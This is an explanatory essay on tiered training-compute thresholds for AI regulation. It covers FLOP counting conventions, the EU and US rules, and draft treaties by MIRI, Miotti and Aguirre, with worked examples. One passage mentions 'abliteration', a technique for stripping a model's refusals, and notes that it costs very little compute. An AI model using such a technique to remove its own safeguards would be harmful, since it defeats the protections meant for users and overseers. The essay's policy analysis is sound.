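# Tiered compute thresholds for AI: when to raise and when to lower the limits as AI speeds up science

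## What a compute threshold is and how training compute is counted

A compute threshold is an amount of computation set in law. Anyone who uses more than that amount to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on a duty, which may be to notify a government, to test the model, to get a licence, or not to train it at all. In training, a developer feeds a model large amounts of data and adjusts its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until its outputs improve. Training consists almost entirely of arithmetic, and compute thresholds appeal to regulators in large part because a developer can work out the amount of arithmetic before the model exists.

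*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the two best-known thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations, and its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks. A US executive order of 2023 used 10^26. Both numbers are fixed, but methods, chips and budgets change every year, so lawmakers have to decide when to move the thresholds and in which direction. This is harder when a rule has several thresholds and a different duty in each band between them (a tier), and harder still when the thresholds are very low. A hypothetical schedule that starts at 10^20 operations and rises to 10^22, which is not any government's policy, is useful to examine because training at that scale costs somewhere between tens and thousands of dollars,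 and small choices about how to count operations start to determine who falls under the rule.

### Operations and operations per second

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or cluster of chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to its speed. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, runs at up to 312 trillion FLOP/s. Heim and Koessler calculate that it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

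President Biden's Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), used both units. Companies had to report to the government on any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The reports covered their training plans, who held the finished parameters and how they guarded them, and the results of tests in which people tried to elicit harmful behaviour. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Owners also had to report the location and computing power of any cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second, if its machines were in a single data centre and connected at over 100 gigabits per second. A further provision, on foreign customers of American cloud companies, applied to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster of that speed.

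A cluster at the order's limit can perform 10^20 FLOP per second. Running constantly at its peak, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. That rate takes roughly a hundred thousand top-end chips, whereas one such chip could perform a total of 10^20 FLOP, the limit in a hypothetical low tier, in about a day. People do confuse the rate with the total. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law-firm briefing by Harned, gives the order's cluster limit as "10^20 FLOPs", which a reader could easily take for a total.

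President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). His 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets no compute threshold and instead uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to identify "covered frontier models". The thresholds that remain in other jurisdictions apply to training. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing regime imposes a duty on inference, the computation used to run a finished model.

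### From model size to FLOP, and from FLOP to chip time

For the language models that dominate the field, a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The 6 comes from following one token through the model. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while the training software works backwards to find out how to adjust that parameter.

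Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 170 billion tokens takes about 10^22 FLOP.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on counting, with worked examples showing that a model's size alone does not determine its training compute. A model with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another, more than six times as large but trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Repeated tokens count each time they are used, so when one developer ran 61 billion tokens through a model 164 times, the Commission counted ten trillion tokens. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N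 in the formula is the number of active parameters.

The annex also allows a second, hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and their utilisation, the share of that peak they actually achieved. The same formula can also convert a legal limit into chip time. A convenient round figure for the H100, a 2022 Nvidia AI chip commonly used as a yardstick, is 10^15 useful operations a second. The Commission's own example uses about half that, based on a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation.

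| Training compute | One H100 at 10^15 useful FLOP/s | One H100 on the Commission's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 28 hours | 56 hours |
| 10^22 FLOP | 116 days | 234 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 years | 64 years |

A thousand chips at the faster rate would finish 10^22 FLOP in under three hours and 10^24 in under twelve days.

The gap between the two columns comes from number format and utilisation. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so 10^15 useful operations a second is nearly all of its peak speed in 16-bit or about half in 8-bit. Utilisation can vary widely even within one project. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters built a model by further training Qwen3.5, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download). The chips reached about 85% of peak speed while the model read long documents and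 about 35% (plus or minus 16.5 percentage points) in the first round of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from scores. Assuming a flat 30% throughout would have cut the estimated total by more than half. The European Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%. An error of that size could put a run close to a threshold on the wrong side of it, but would not do so for a run a factor of ten away.

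### What goes into the total

Counting training compute requires deciding which operations to include, and Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard. Most published figures cover only the final pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out the trial runs before it and the training after it.

Anthony Aguirre proposes a far more inclusive count in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025). He starts from a "compute causal graph", which lists every digital computation whose result, had it been different, could have changed a given output of a model. Training compute is everything on that list that went into making the network, including data preparation. If another AI model produced some of the data, that model's training counts too, and so on back to the point where a human made a significant change to the input. The count for a fine-tuned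 model (one trained further for a purpose) therefore includes all the training compute of the model it started from, and the count for a distilled model (a small one trained on the outputs of a large one) includes the large model's. Trial models that people looked at and threw away don't count, because a human judgement separates them from the one they kept.

This definition is clear but hard to apply, because text from the open web now contains a lot of unlabelled AI output and no developer can trace each page to the model that wrote it. The European Commission therefore lets developers leave out publicly accessible synthetic data, on the ground that it may be indistinguishable from other public data. Developers must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples they discard. If a model wrote a hundred samples and the developer kept ten, the operations behind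 all hundred count. Developers must also count the earlier training of any weights (another word for parameters) that they merged into the model or started from. They do not count safety tests or failed experiments that only taught the staff something. Unlike Aguirre, the Commission also excludes the training of the parent model in distillation.

That exclusion creates a loophole. Harned describes a company that trains a teacher model with more than 10^25 FLOP, never sells it in Europe, and uses it to produce a student model that is nearly as capable but falls below the threshold. The AI Act partly addresses this, because the Commission can also classify a model by its measured capabilities. Harned also asks how to count compute when models are combined. Researchers linked six openly available models so that each worked with the others' answers, and the ensemble beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a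 benchmark. The researchers did not merge any weights, and it is unclear whose training compute should count toward the ensemble's total.

Unlike Aguirre, Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that the measured relationships between compute and performance describe pretraining, and that later training usually adds only around 1% to the total, with 14% the most they had seen in a large model. They also argue that having to re-measure compute after every adjustment would overburden the many firms that adapt other people's models. They concede that post-training improvements can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, and they would allow for this when setting the threshold. The 1% figure is now dated. In the Thomson project, reinforcement learning took 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly as much as the 2.5 × 10^23 used for continued pretraining,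 though that comparison leaves out the compute previously used to train Qwen3.5.

A hypothetical case shows how much the counting conventions differ. A company downloads a model that someone else pretrained with 10^24 FLOP. A larger private model, trained with 10^25 FLOP, uses 10^20 FLOP to generate training data for it. The company then trains the downloaded model on that data with another 10^21 FLOP.

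| What the rule counts | Total in FLOP |
|---|---|
| The company's own operations only | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Pretraining only (Heim and Koessler) | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Cumulative compute (European Commission) | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| The whole causal graph (Aguirre) | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The highest total is ten thousand times the lowest, and only the lowest would allow the company to proceed under a limit of 10^22.

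Real developers face the same choice. Chen and colleagues followed the Commission's hardware method for each stage, including the 32 chips that ran "judge" models to grade answers, and counted 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. They left out the training of Qwen3.5 itself. Qwen3.5 uses 17 billion parameters per token, so training it took about 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens. If it was trained on more than five trillion tokens, that took more compute than all the work Thomson Reuters did. Chen and colleagues' statement that the model is well below 10^25 FLOP is based on the count that excludes Qwen3.5's training.

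Before the main project, the team did smaller runs to retrain two Qwen models and align their values with the institution's. The large model's retraining used 5.1 × 10^20 FLOP and took 210 chip-hours, while the small model's used 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. A limit of 10^22 FLOP that excluded the compute used to train the base model would let almost anyone retrain a 397-billion-parameter model like this. If that compute were included, the limit would apply to a job that a mid-sized firm can finish in an afternoon.

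Legislators have tried to ease the dilemma by setting separate thresholds for people who modify models. Under the European rules, a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes its legal provider only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training did, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for the same purpose, as Pistillo and colleagues note.

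The last choice is how to count operations in different number formats. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer who switches to lower-precision numbers therefore gets more counted FLOP from the same chips in the same time, and reaches a limit sooner. The American order counted both integer and floating-point operations, whereas the AI Act mentions only floating-point ones. The Commission's conventions do not bind courts, but they do guide enforcement, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

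### The case for compute as a first filter

Regulators use total training compute even though there is much room for dispute over how to count it. The argument for using it is that every measure that reveals more about a model is harder to get or comes too late. This argument rests on a few premises, some stronger than others.

The most important argument for using compute is that it roughly tracks ability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute spent on a model and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, and a more able model can do more damage if somebody misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of training runs, calls compute a useful proxy for capabilities. But the argument depends on three correlations, between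 compute and loss, loss and ability, and ability and risk. Heim and Koessler grant that none is perfect, which makes compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. On some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Better methods also weaken the link over the years by reducing the compute needed for a given ability. The argument therefore supports a narrower claim, that at any one time, with the methods then in use, a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold generally gets a weaker model. It is much easier to adjust a model's score on a particular test without weakening the model.

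Compute has a clearer advantage in timing, because it can be calculated before training from the planned number of parameters and tokens. A regulator can therefore require good security during the run. Tests of what a model does have to wait until it exists, by which point thieves may have copied it or the developer may have started using it internally. Heim and Koessler add that companies have a strong incentive to forecast compute accurately when a run costs millions. That incentive is weaker at 10^20 FLOP, where a researcher may start a run without a forecast, although the same formula still works.

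Outsiders could also check the figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and can report that without seeing the customer's data or designs. For now, though, regulators take developers at their word. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no jurisdiction it examined had an independent technical means of verifying reported compute or discovering unreported runs. Whether outsiders could check small runs depends on how closely they can monitor the chips.

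The remaining premise is that a compute threshold spares small developers because compute costs money. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, the chips alone cost about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for one of 10^26, which is more than university groups and start-ups spend. But this protection depends entirely on how high the threshold is. Scaled down, the same estimate gives about $7,000 for 10^22 FLOP and about $70 for 10^20. A rule at that level would cover students and hobbyists, so its supporters could not defend it by saying that it spares small developers.

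Even at the levels where every premise holds, Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold only to trigger scrutiny through notification, model evaluations and a risk assessment. They think the results of that scrutiny should then determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. Regulators in other fields use thresholds in the same way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration and only then studies the site in detail. The EU's Digital Services Act requires closer assessment of the risks from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

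They add two qualifications that matter for tiered thresholds. First, other things equal, a stricter duty should have a higher threshold, so that the heaviest burdens fall on the fewest models. Second, a regulator may impose some safeguards as a precaution based on compute alone, provided it can lift them once tests show that the model does not need them. A reporting duty at 10^22 FLOP is fairly consistent with this advice, except that it would reach so many people. A ban at 10^22 FLOP conflicts with the advice because it would impose the harshest duty at a very low threshold and leave no model to test. Anyone who proposes such a ban has to argue that the danger lies in what developers might learn to do with small amounts of compute, or that no available test is reliable enough.

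## Tiers: what different limits would allow, report or forbid

A tiered scheme uses a series of rising thresholds to divide compute into bands, each with its own rule. Proposals set very different thresholds, but nearly all take their rules from the same four options: no requirements, reporting, licensing and prohibition.

Above a reporting threshold, a developer has to tell the government about a run but can go ahead with it. Above a licensing threshold, the developer has to wait for permission. Above a prohibition threshold, nobody can give permission unless the rule contains an exemption or somebody changes the threshold. In practice, licensing can become a slow form of reporting if officials approve every application, or a ban if they refuse every one.

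The harm from setting a threshold at the wrong level depends on what it triggers. If a reporting threshold is ten times too low, many people fill in needless forms and officials have to read them. If a ban threshold is ten times too low, models between that threshold and the correct one never get built, so nobody learns whether they were harmless. If a ban threshold is ten times too high, a dangerous model may exist before anyone has the power to stop it.

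### The MIRI agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty based on very low compute thresholds in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead the coalition that runs the treaty, which no government has adopted.

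Anyone could do a training run of up to 10^22 FLOP without telling the coalition. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need a declaration, approval in advance and monitoring. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. People could keep using models that already exist when the agreement starts, however much compute went into them, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues call 10^22 FLOP the "Monitored Threshold", but it works as a strict licensing requirement. Before a run starts, the developer's country has to report all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China have to be at the data centre and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The run may use only training methods on an approved list. During the run, the coalition's technical staff can ask for copies of the unfinished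 model and order a pause if its abilities or behaviour worry them.

The technical staff can also grant exemptions ("carve-outs") for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exempt project might exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or get a presumption of approval in the middle band. The draft counts either raw operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't reduce the total by switching number formats.

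### How well the reasons support the numbers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choices and acknowledges how little evidence there is to guide them. Its answer to how high a threshold would be too high is "Unfortunately, nobody knows." Scaling laws can predict a model's loss from its training compute, but no one can reliably tell from a given loss whether a model will have a particular ability, such as automating AI research. The laws also assume fixed methods and data, and both are improving quickly.

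The team concludes from this ignorance that the limit should be low, and compares the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead and should brake. This is a good argument for caution if you accept that there is a cliff, but it doesn't establish how low the limit should be, since it would support a ban at 10^23 just as well as one at 10^24.

The 10^24 FLOP limit is based on the compute used to train existing models. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both were near the frontier in 2025, and the team judged that even frontier models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. A ban at 10^24 therefore leaves a three- to fivefold safety margin below models that seemed tolerable.

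That margin is thin by the team's own figures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years later. It cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year, and added that the recent trend looked faster. At threefold a year, a fivefold margin lasts less than eighteen months, so it would be gone at about the time the ban began. Safety would then depend on the models of 2025 having been well short of danger. The same document lists reasons to doubt that they were, including that AI companies could no longer rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons.

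The agreement bans research into better methods as well as large training runs. The free band below 10^22 depends entirely on this ban. Models of that size have been harmless so far, and the team calls it a gamble that no illicit research will change this. But inspectors check a run's methods only above 10^22, so someone could test a new method below that level without inspection.

A good deal of research needs little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past improvements in methods and estimates how many operations each took to develop. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation among those that need a non-negligible amount of compute will take 10^24 FLOP. A ban at 10^24 would then still allow half of those innovations, and all the ones that need hardly any compute. The requirements also vary over so many orders of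 magnitude that doubling or halving a cap barely changes the share it blocks. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise assumes that a limit on training compute alone would not pause progress, because data and methods would keep improving. A government that copied MIRI's thresholds without its research ban would have a much weaker rule.

Another reason for 10^22, and a sound one, is that ordinary users won't cross it by accident. Reaching 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on sixteen H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that much hardware. But people can rent chips, and at the chip prices behind Heim and Koessler's estimate, the same run costs about $7,000, so a student with a modest grant could still exceed the limit on purpose.

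The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training is a compromise. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues thought it hopeless to stop people using these models but feasible to stop large modifications. The Thomson project, in which Thomson Reuters retrained an open-weight model, is a useful test of the limit. Its large model took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP of further training, and Chen and colleagues report that its small one took 1.6 × 10^23. The large model would be illegal even if each stage counted as a separate run, because its continued pretraining and its reinforcement learning each exceeded 10^23 FLOP. The small one might be legal if the stages were counted that way. The draft sets its limits per run, but its articles on definitions and training leave unclear whether successive runs on one model count together.

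The work that changed the large model's values took only 5.1 × 10^20 FLOP, about a twentieth of the amount allowed without approval. The same team ran a trial of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse requests, which took eight chips fifteen minutes and used 4.9 × 10^18 FLOP. Changing what a model is willing to do takes much less compute than teaching it a great deal that is new, and a limit of 10^23 FLOP restrains only the latter. That suits an agreement meant to prevent superintelligence, but it offers almost no protection against someone who wants to misuse an existing model.

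### An earlier treaty and a much higher cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed a ban at 10^24 FLOP. The draft treaty also sets a "Danger Threshold" at 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which MIRI's licence begins. Anyone developing or using a system between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow appropriate safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits.

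The ban is also much broader than MIRI's. It covers the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any system above 10^24 FLOP, including existing ones. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists three openly downloadable models above that level: Qwen-72B at 1.3 × 10^24, Falcon-180B at 3.8 × 10^24 and Llama-3-70B at 6.3 × 10^24. Everyone with a copy of one would have had to delete it. The draft also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do most training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, so a literal reading would leave out most of the computation the treaty is meant to limit.

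Miotti (2023) gives the reasons for 10^24 in a companion paper, *Taking control*. The paper describes 10^24 as "around the size of ChatGPT" and cites GPT-4's high scores on law exams, predictions that human-level AI was a few years away, and an old forecast of when computers would match the brain's processing power. It adds that the vast majority of AI development needs far less compute. These are reasons to set a limit near or below the 2023 frontier, but like the fog argument, they don't justify a specific number. Miotti expected the thresholds to fall as methods improved, yet MIRI's team chose the same 10^24 two years later. If methods became three times as efficient each year, 10^24 FLOP could by then do what required 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023.

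*Taking control* would also exempt a single international laboratory from its ban, whereas MIRI exempts certain activities. The laboratory would work under tight security and be the world's only project to build human-level AI. This would move the most dangerous research to one place, while MIRI's agreement is meant to stop it everywhere.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes a hard limit a thousand times higher. It would ban training above 10^27 FLOP, which was more than any existing model had used, and cap the speed of a running system at 10^20 FLOP/s. Developers would have to report the compute of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP or run at more than 10^18 FLOP/s. Part of the gap between 10^24 and 10^27 exists because Aguirre also counts the compute used to generate any AI-made training data, but most of it exists because the cap is meant to prevent a runaway to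 superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent human-level AI powerful enough to disrupt society "unless it is quite low".

Aguirre sorts systems below the cap by three traits: autonomy, generality and intelligence. If a system is strong in at most one, its developer has no duties before training. If it is strong in two, the developer must register it with a national authority, and if it is strong in all three, the developer must get a safety and security plan approved in advance. These traits match the duties to the danger better than compute does. But a developer has to predict the traits of a model that doesn't exist yet, and regulators turned to compute largely to avoid such predictions. Aguirre relies on the courts to make up for some of this difficulty. The makers of a system strong in all three traits would be liable for any harm it did, even without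 proof of fault, though models at or below a tenth of the caps could claim an exemption.

| Proposal | No compute-based duty up to | Duty in the middle band | Ban above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 10^24 FLOP (new training) |
| Miotti | 10^21 FLOP | Proof of safeguards | 10^24 FLOP (including possession and use) |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | Reporting, plus duties based on traits | 10^27 FLOP |

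### Which models sit between 10^20 and 10^22

None of these proposals bans training at 10^22 FLOP, let alone 10^20. Past training runs at that scale help show what such a limit would do.

Coursework, small experiments and light retraining fit below 10^20 FLOP. By the usual formula, training a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. Scientific projects can use a noticeable part of the allowance before training begins. *C3P* (2026) describes a model that relates bacterial proteins to the stretches of DNA that control them. Its developers first ran 26 million proteins through an existing protein model, which alone took 8 × 10^18 FLOP.

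The range from 10^20 to 10^22 contains many useful protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as a language model learns from text. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) estimates that Meta's ESM2-150M used about 10^21 FLOP, AMPLIFY-120M used 1.6 × 10^21 and ProtBERT used 6 × 10^21. The ESM2-150M figure was reconstructed because the original publications gave no total. Two methods gave similar results, 9.2 × 10^20 from the 6 × N × D formula and 1.0 × 10^21 from scaling AMPLIFY's published compute.

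Estimates for ProtBERT differ more. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* lists it among models trained with 10^22 FLOP or more. Under MIRI's thresholds, a new model like ProtBERT would need either no permission or signed approval from two governments, depending on which estimate is right.

The training compute for GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecasting model, is almost exactly at the same limit. GraphCast trained on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips for about four weeks, according to *GPU Cloud for AI Weather and Climate Modeling in 2026*, a guide from the cloud vendor Spheron. Each chip has a peak speed of about 275 trillion operations per second, so the total is 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP at 50% utilisation and 8.5 × 10^21 at 40%. The model has only about 37 million parameters, so few people would guess from its size that it was near a legal limit.

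General-purpose language models mostly take more compute to train. *UberWeb* (2026) estimates the training compute of fifteen fairly small ones. The estimates range from 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, for a model with 3 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight Chinese model trained on 36 trillion tokens. Qwen3-8B runs on a good gaming computer, but MIRI's ban would forbid training a new model with that much compute.

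| Model | Purpose | Training compute in FLOP | A new model of this size under MIRI's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-150M | Proteins | 1 × 10^21 | Free |
| AMPLIFY-120M | Proteins | 1.6 × 10^21 | Free |
| ProtBERT | Proteins | 6 × 10^21, or over 10^22 | Free or approval |
| GraphCast | Weather | About 10^22 | Free or approval |
| Sarvam-1 | Language | 4.8 × 10^22 | Approval |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Language | 5.4 × 10^22 | Approval |
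| SmolLM3-3B | Language | 1.9 × 10^23 | Approval |
| Qwen3-4B | Language | 8.6 × 10^23 | Approval |
| Qwen3-8B | Language | 1.7 × 10^24 | Ban |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Language | 3 × 10^24 | Ban |
| GPT-4 | Language | 2.2 × 10^25 | Ban |

A ban at 10^22 would therefore forbid new language models like those in the *UberWeb* comparison. It would still allow most of the smaller protein models, but a group that wanted to improve on GraphCast would probably have to stop. A ban at 10^20 would forbid the protein models too.

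A limit of 10^20 FLOP would also affect very different people from a limit of 10^22. A gaming card with a tenth of an H100's useful speed would reach 10^20 FLOP in about twelve days, so hobbyists could break the rule at home without knowing it, and students would break it during an ordinary thesis. This fails MIRI's own test that ordinary users should not cross a threshold by mistake. Even a reporting duty at that level would be a problem, because most of the people who had to report would never have heard of the rule. A limit of 10^22 would not affect hobbyists or most students. It would apply to university groups with larger projects in biology or weather, start-ups that build small language models, and established companies that retrain big ones.

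A limit of 10^24 FLOP would affect developers with about a million dollars to spend on a training run, including some governments. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) considers whether Brazil and Mexico could train national models for uses such as education, legal reasoning and administration. It assumes a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is far below the frontier but three times the limit in MIRI's ban. Under the ban, either country could still run older models and adapt them with up to 10^23 FLOP.

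The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) notes that somebody worried about job losses might want a threshold so low that no new model ever outperforms the existing ones. A ban between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP would serve that aim better than a ban at 10^24. MIRI's team has a different goal. It expects the truly dangerous level to lie somewhere above the best existing models and sets its threshold below today's frontier only as a precaution. Anyone who proposes a ban at 10^22 would have to defend the stricter goal, or show that methods have improved so much that 10^22 FLOP has become dangerous in itself.

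### Lower and higher limits for particular fields

Compute is a poor guide to what a model is for. Epoch AI found that the first two models above 10^23 FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017 and which only played board games. A ban at 10^23 FLOP in 2017 would have stopped both of them but allowed GPT and GPT-2, the language models that led to ChatGPT, because they used less compute.

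Thresholds can differ by field. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", a thousand times lower than its general threshold. The argument for a lower threshold is that a biological model can be dangerous at a size that would be ordinary for a chatbot. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that some of these tools could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible, and that rules written for chatbots may do little to address the risk.

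Epoch AI checked which models the biological threshold would cover and found one clearly above it, xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model that took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold, and the compute used for such models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, so the threshold would soon have covered many more. But researchers at Tsinghua University and a Chinese company, BioMap Research, had built xTrimoPGLM-100B, and an American reporting rule had little power over them.

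The word "primarily" left a larger gap. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, was trained with more than 10^23 operations. Its training data included biological databases but was mostly other material, so the lower threshold probably didn't apply. Epoch AI points out that a 10^25-operation language model could be trained on all of the roughly seven billion protein sequences in public databases and still not count as primarily biological.

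Developers could also stay under the threshold by starting from someone else's model. Epoch AI found that 253 of the 1,196 biological models released since September 2024 were fine-tuned versions of existing ones, most often of Meta's ESM-2 family. The top protein language models use about ten times as much compute as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, according to Epoch AI, so a single threshold for all of biology would reach the language models first, even if the specialised tools were more dangerous.

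Mistakes in published figures could also change which models a threshold covers. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Union should apply its strictest AI duties to ESM3, a model that can design proteins. The paper lists the smallest version as having 1.4 billion parameters, 771 billion training tokens and 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP of compute. Those parameters and tokens imply only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the larger figure presumably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters. Using the larger figure would have placed the small model, which anyone can download, far above the American threshold for biology instead of far below it.

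The biological threshold lapsed with the rest of the order in January 2025. MIRI's exemptions would instead allow more compute for activities that look safe. Medical technology is one candidate for exemption, and protein models are an obvious example. The same model could therefore qualify for a stricter limit because it might help make weapons and for a looser one because it might help make medicines. An official would have to choose between them before training began.

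## Who can change a threshold, and by what rule

Unless a compute rule provides another way to change its threshold, the legislature has to pass a new act, which is slow. Drafters can instead set a number that a regulator may amend, publish a schedule that changes the number by known amounts on known dates, or tie it to a measured quantity, such as the compute used to train the largest model so far.

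Heim and Koessler distinguish only between fixed values, which regulators update, and dynamic values, which change automatically according to a rule. A schedule and a tied number are both dynamic in this sense, but a schedule depends only on the calendar, while a tied number depends on what developers do and on whether anyone can find out what they did.

### How the number moves

The simplest schedule multiplies the limit by the same factor every year:

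L = L₀ × r^t

where L₀ is the starting limit, r is the yearly factor and t is the number of years since the start. If the hypothetical rise from 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP took ten years, r would be about 1.58, an increase of 58% a year. The limit would reach 10^21 FLOP after five years, roughly what Meta's protein model ESM2-150M took to train. Anyone who wanted to build a weather model like GraphCast would have to wait until about the tenth year.

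If r is below 1, the limit falls. A regulator that believes methods improve threefold a year, and wants the limit to stay at the same level of ability, would set r at one third. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would then fall to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years.

Heim and Koessler give two examples of a threshold tied to the compute of the highest-compute model at any given time. It could equal that compute or be a tenth of it. If that model had taken 10^27 FLOP, the second threshold would be 10^26. They report that training compute for notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Such a threshold would therefore have roughly quadrupled each year, and would have kept covering only the leading models and those close behind them.

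Most developers don't publish their training compute, so a regulator that tied a threshold to the largest model would need either a reporting duty or a good estimate. A single company could also loosen the rule for everybody by training one enormous model. And the method fails if the threshold triggers a ban. If nobody may use more than a tenth of the largest existing model's training compute, nobody can legally train a larger one, and the limit never moves again. A ban would have to be tied to something that keeps changing while the ban is in force, such as the measured efficiency of training methods. Errors in that measurement would compound. If methods improved threefold a year but the regulator measured fourfold, after five years its limit would be about a quarter of what it should be.

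### Speed, certainty and lobbying

A threshold tied to data that developers report can change fastest, provided that they report promptly. A scheduled threshold changes on time but at a rate chosen years earlier, so it would not adjust if a discovery made training ten times cheaper overnight. A regulator could respond to the discovery but would need time to spot it, consult and decide. Heim and Koessler wanted American officials to check at least every couple of months whether their threshold needed updating, much more often than most regulators conduct reviews.

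A company planning a data centre needs to predict where the limit will be in three years, while a company about to start a run needs legal certainty that the run is lawful today. A fixed number provides that certainty, but the company planning a data centre can only guess at the future limit. A schedule meets both needs. A tied number may meet neither, since a rival's announcement could move the limit in the middle of a three-month run. Drafters could fix most of this by having an official publish the figure once a year and by holding each run to the limit in force on the day it began.

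Whichever method the drafters choose, lowering a threshold may bring existing models under a rule that did not apply when their developers trained them. The rule therefore has to specify whether the owners of those models take on the new duties. Raising a threshold avoids this problem because it only releases people from duties.

Lobbyists target whoever has discretion over the threshold. If a regulator can amend it, companies just above it have a reason to ask for a higher one at every review, and they will usually care more about the outcome than the public does. If the law sets a schedule, most of the lobbying happens in the months before it passes. Afterwards, anyone who wants a different number has to persuade lawmakers to reopen the schedule, so a bad schedule is as hard to change as a good one. If the threshold is tied to a measurement, the argument shifts to who does the measuring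 and which models count. That argument is more technical, so fewer outsiders will follow it.

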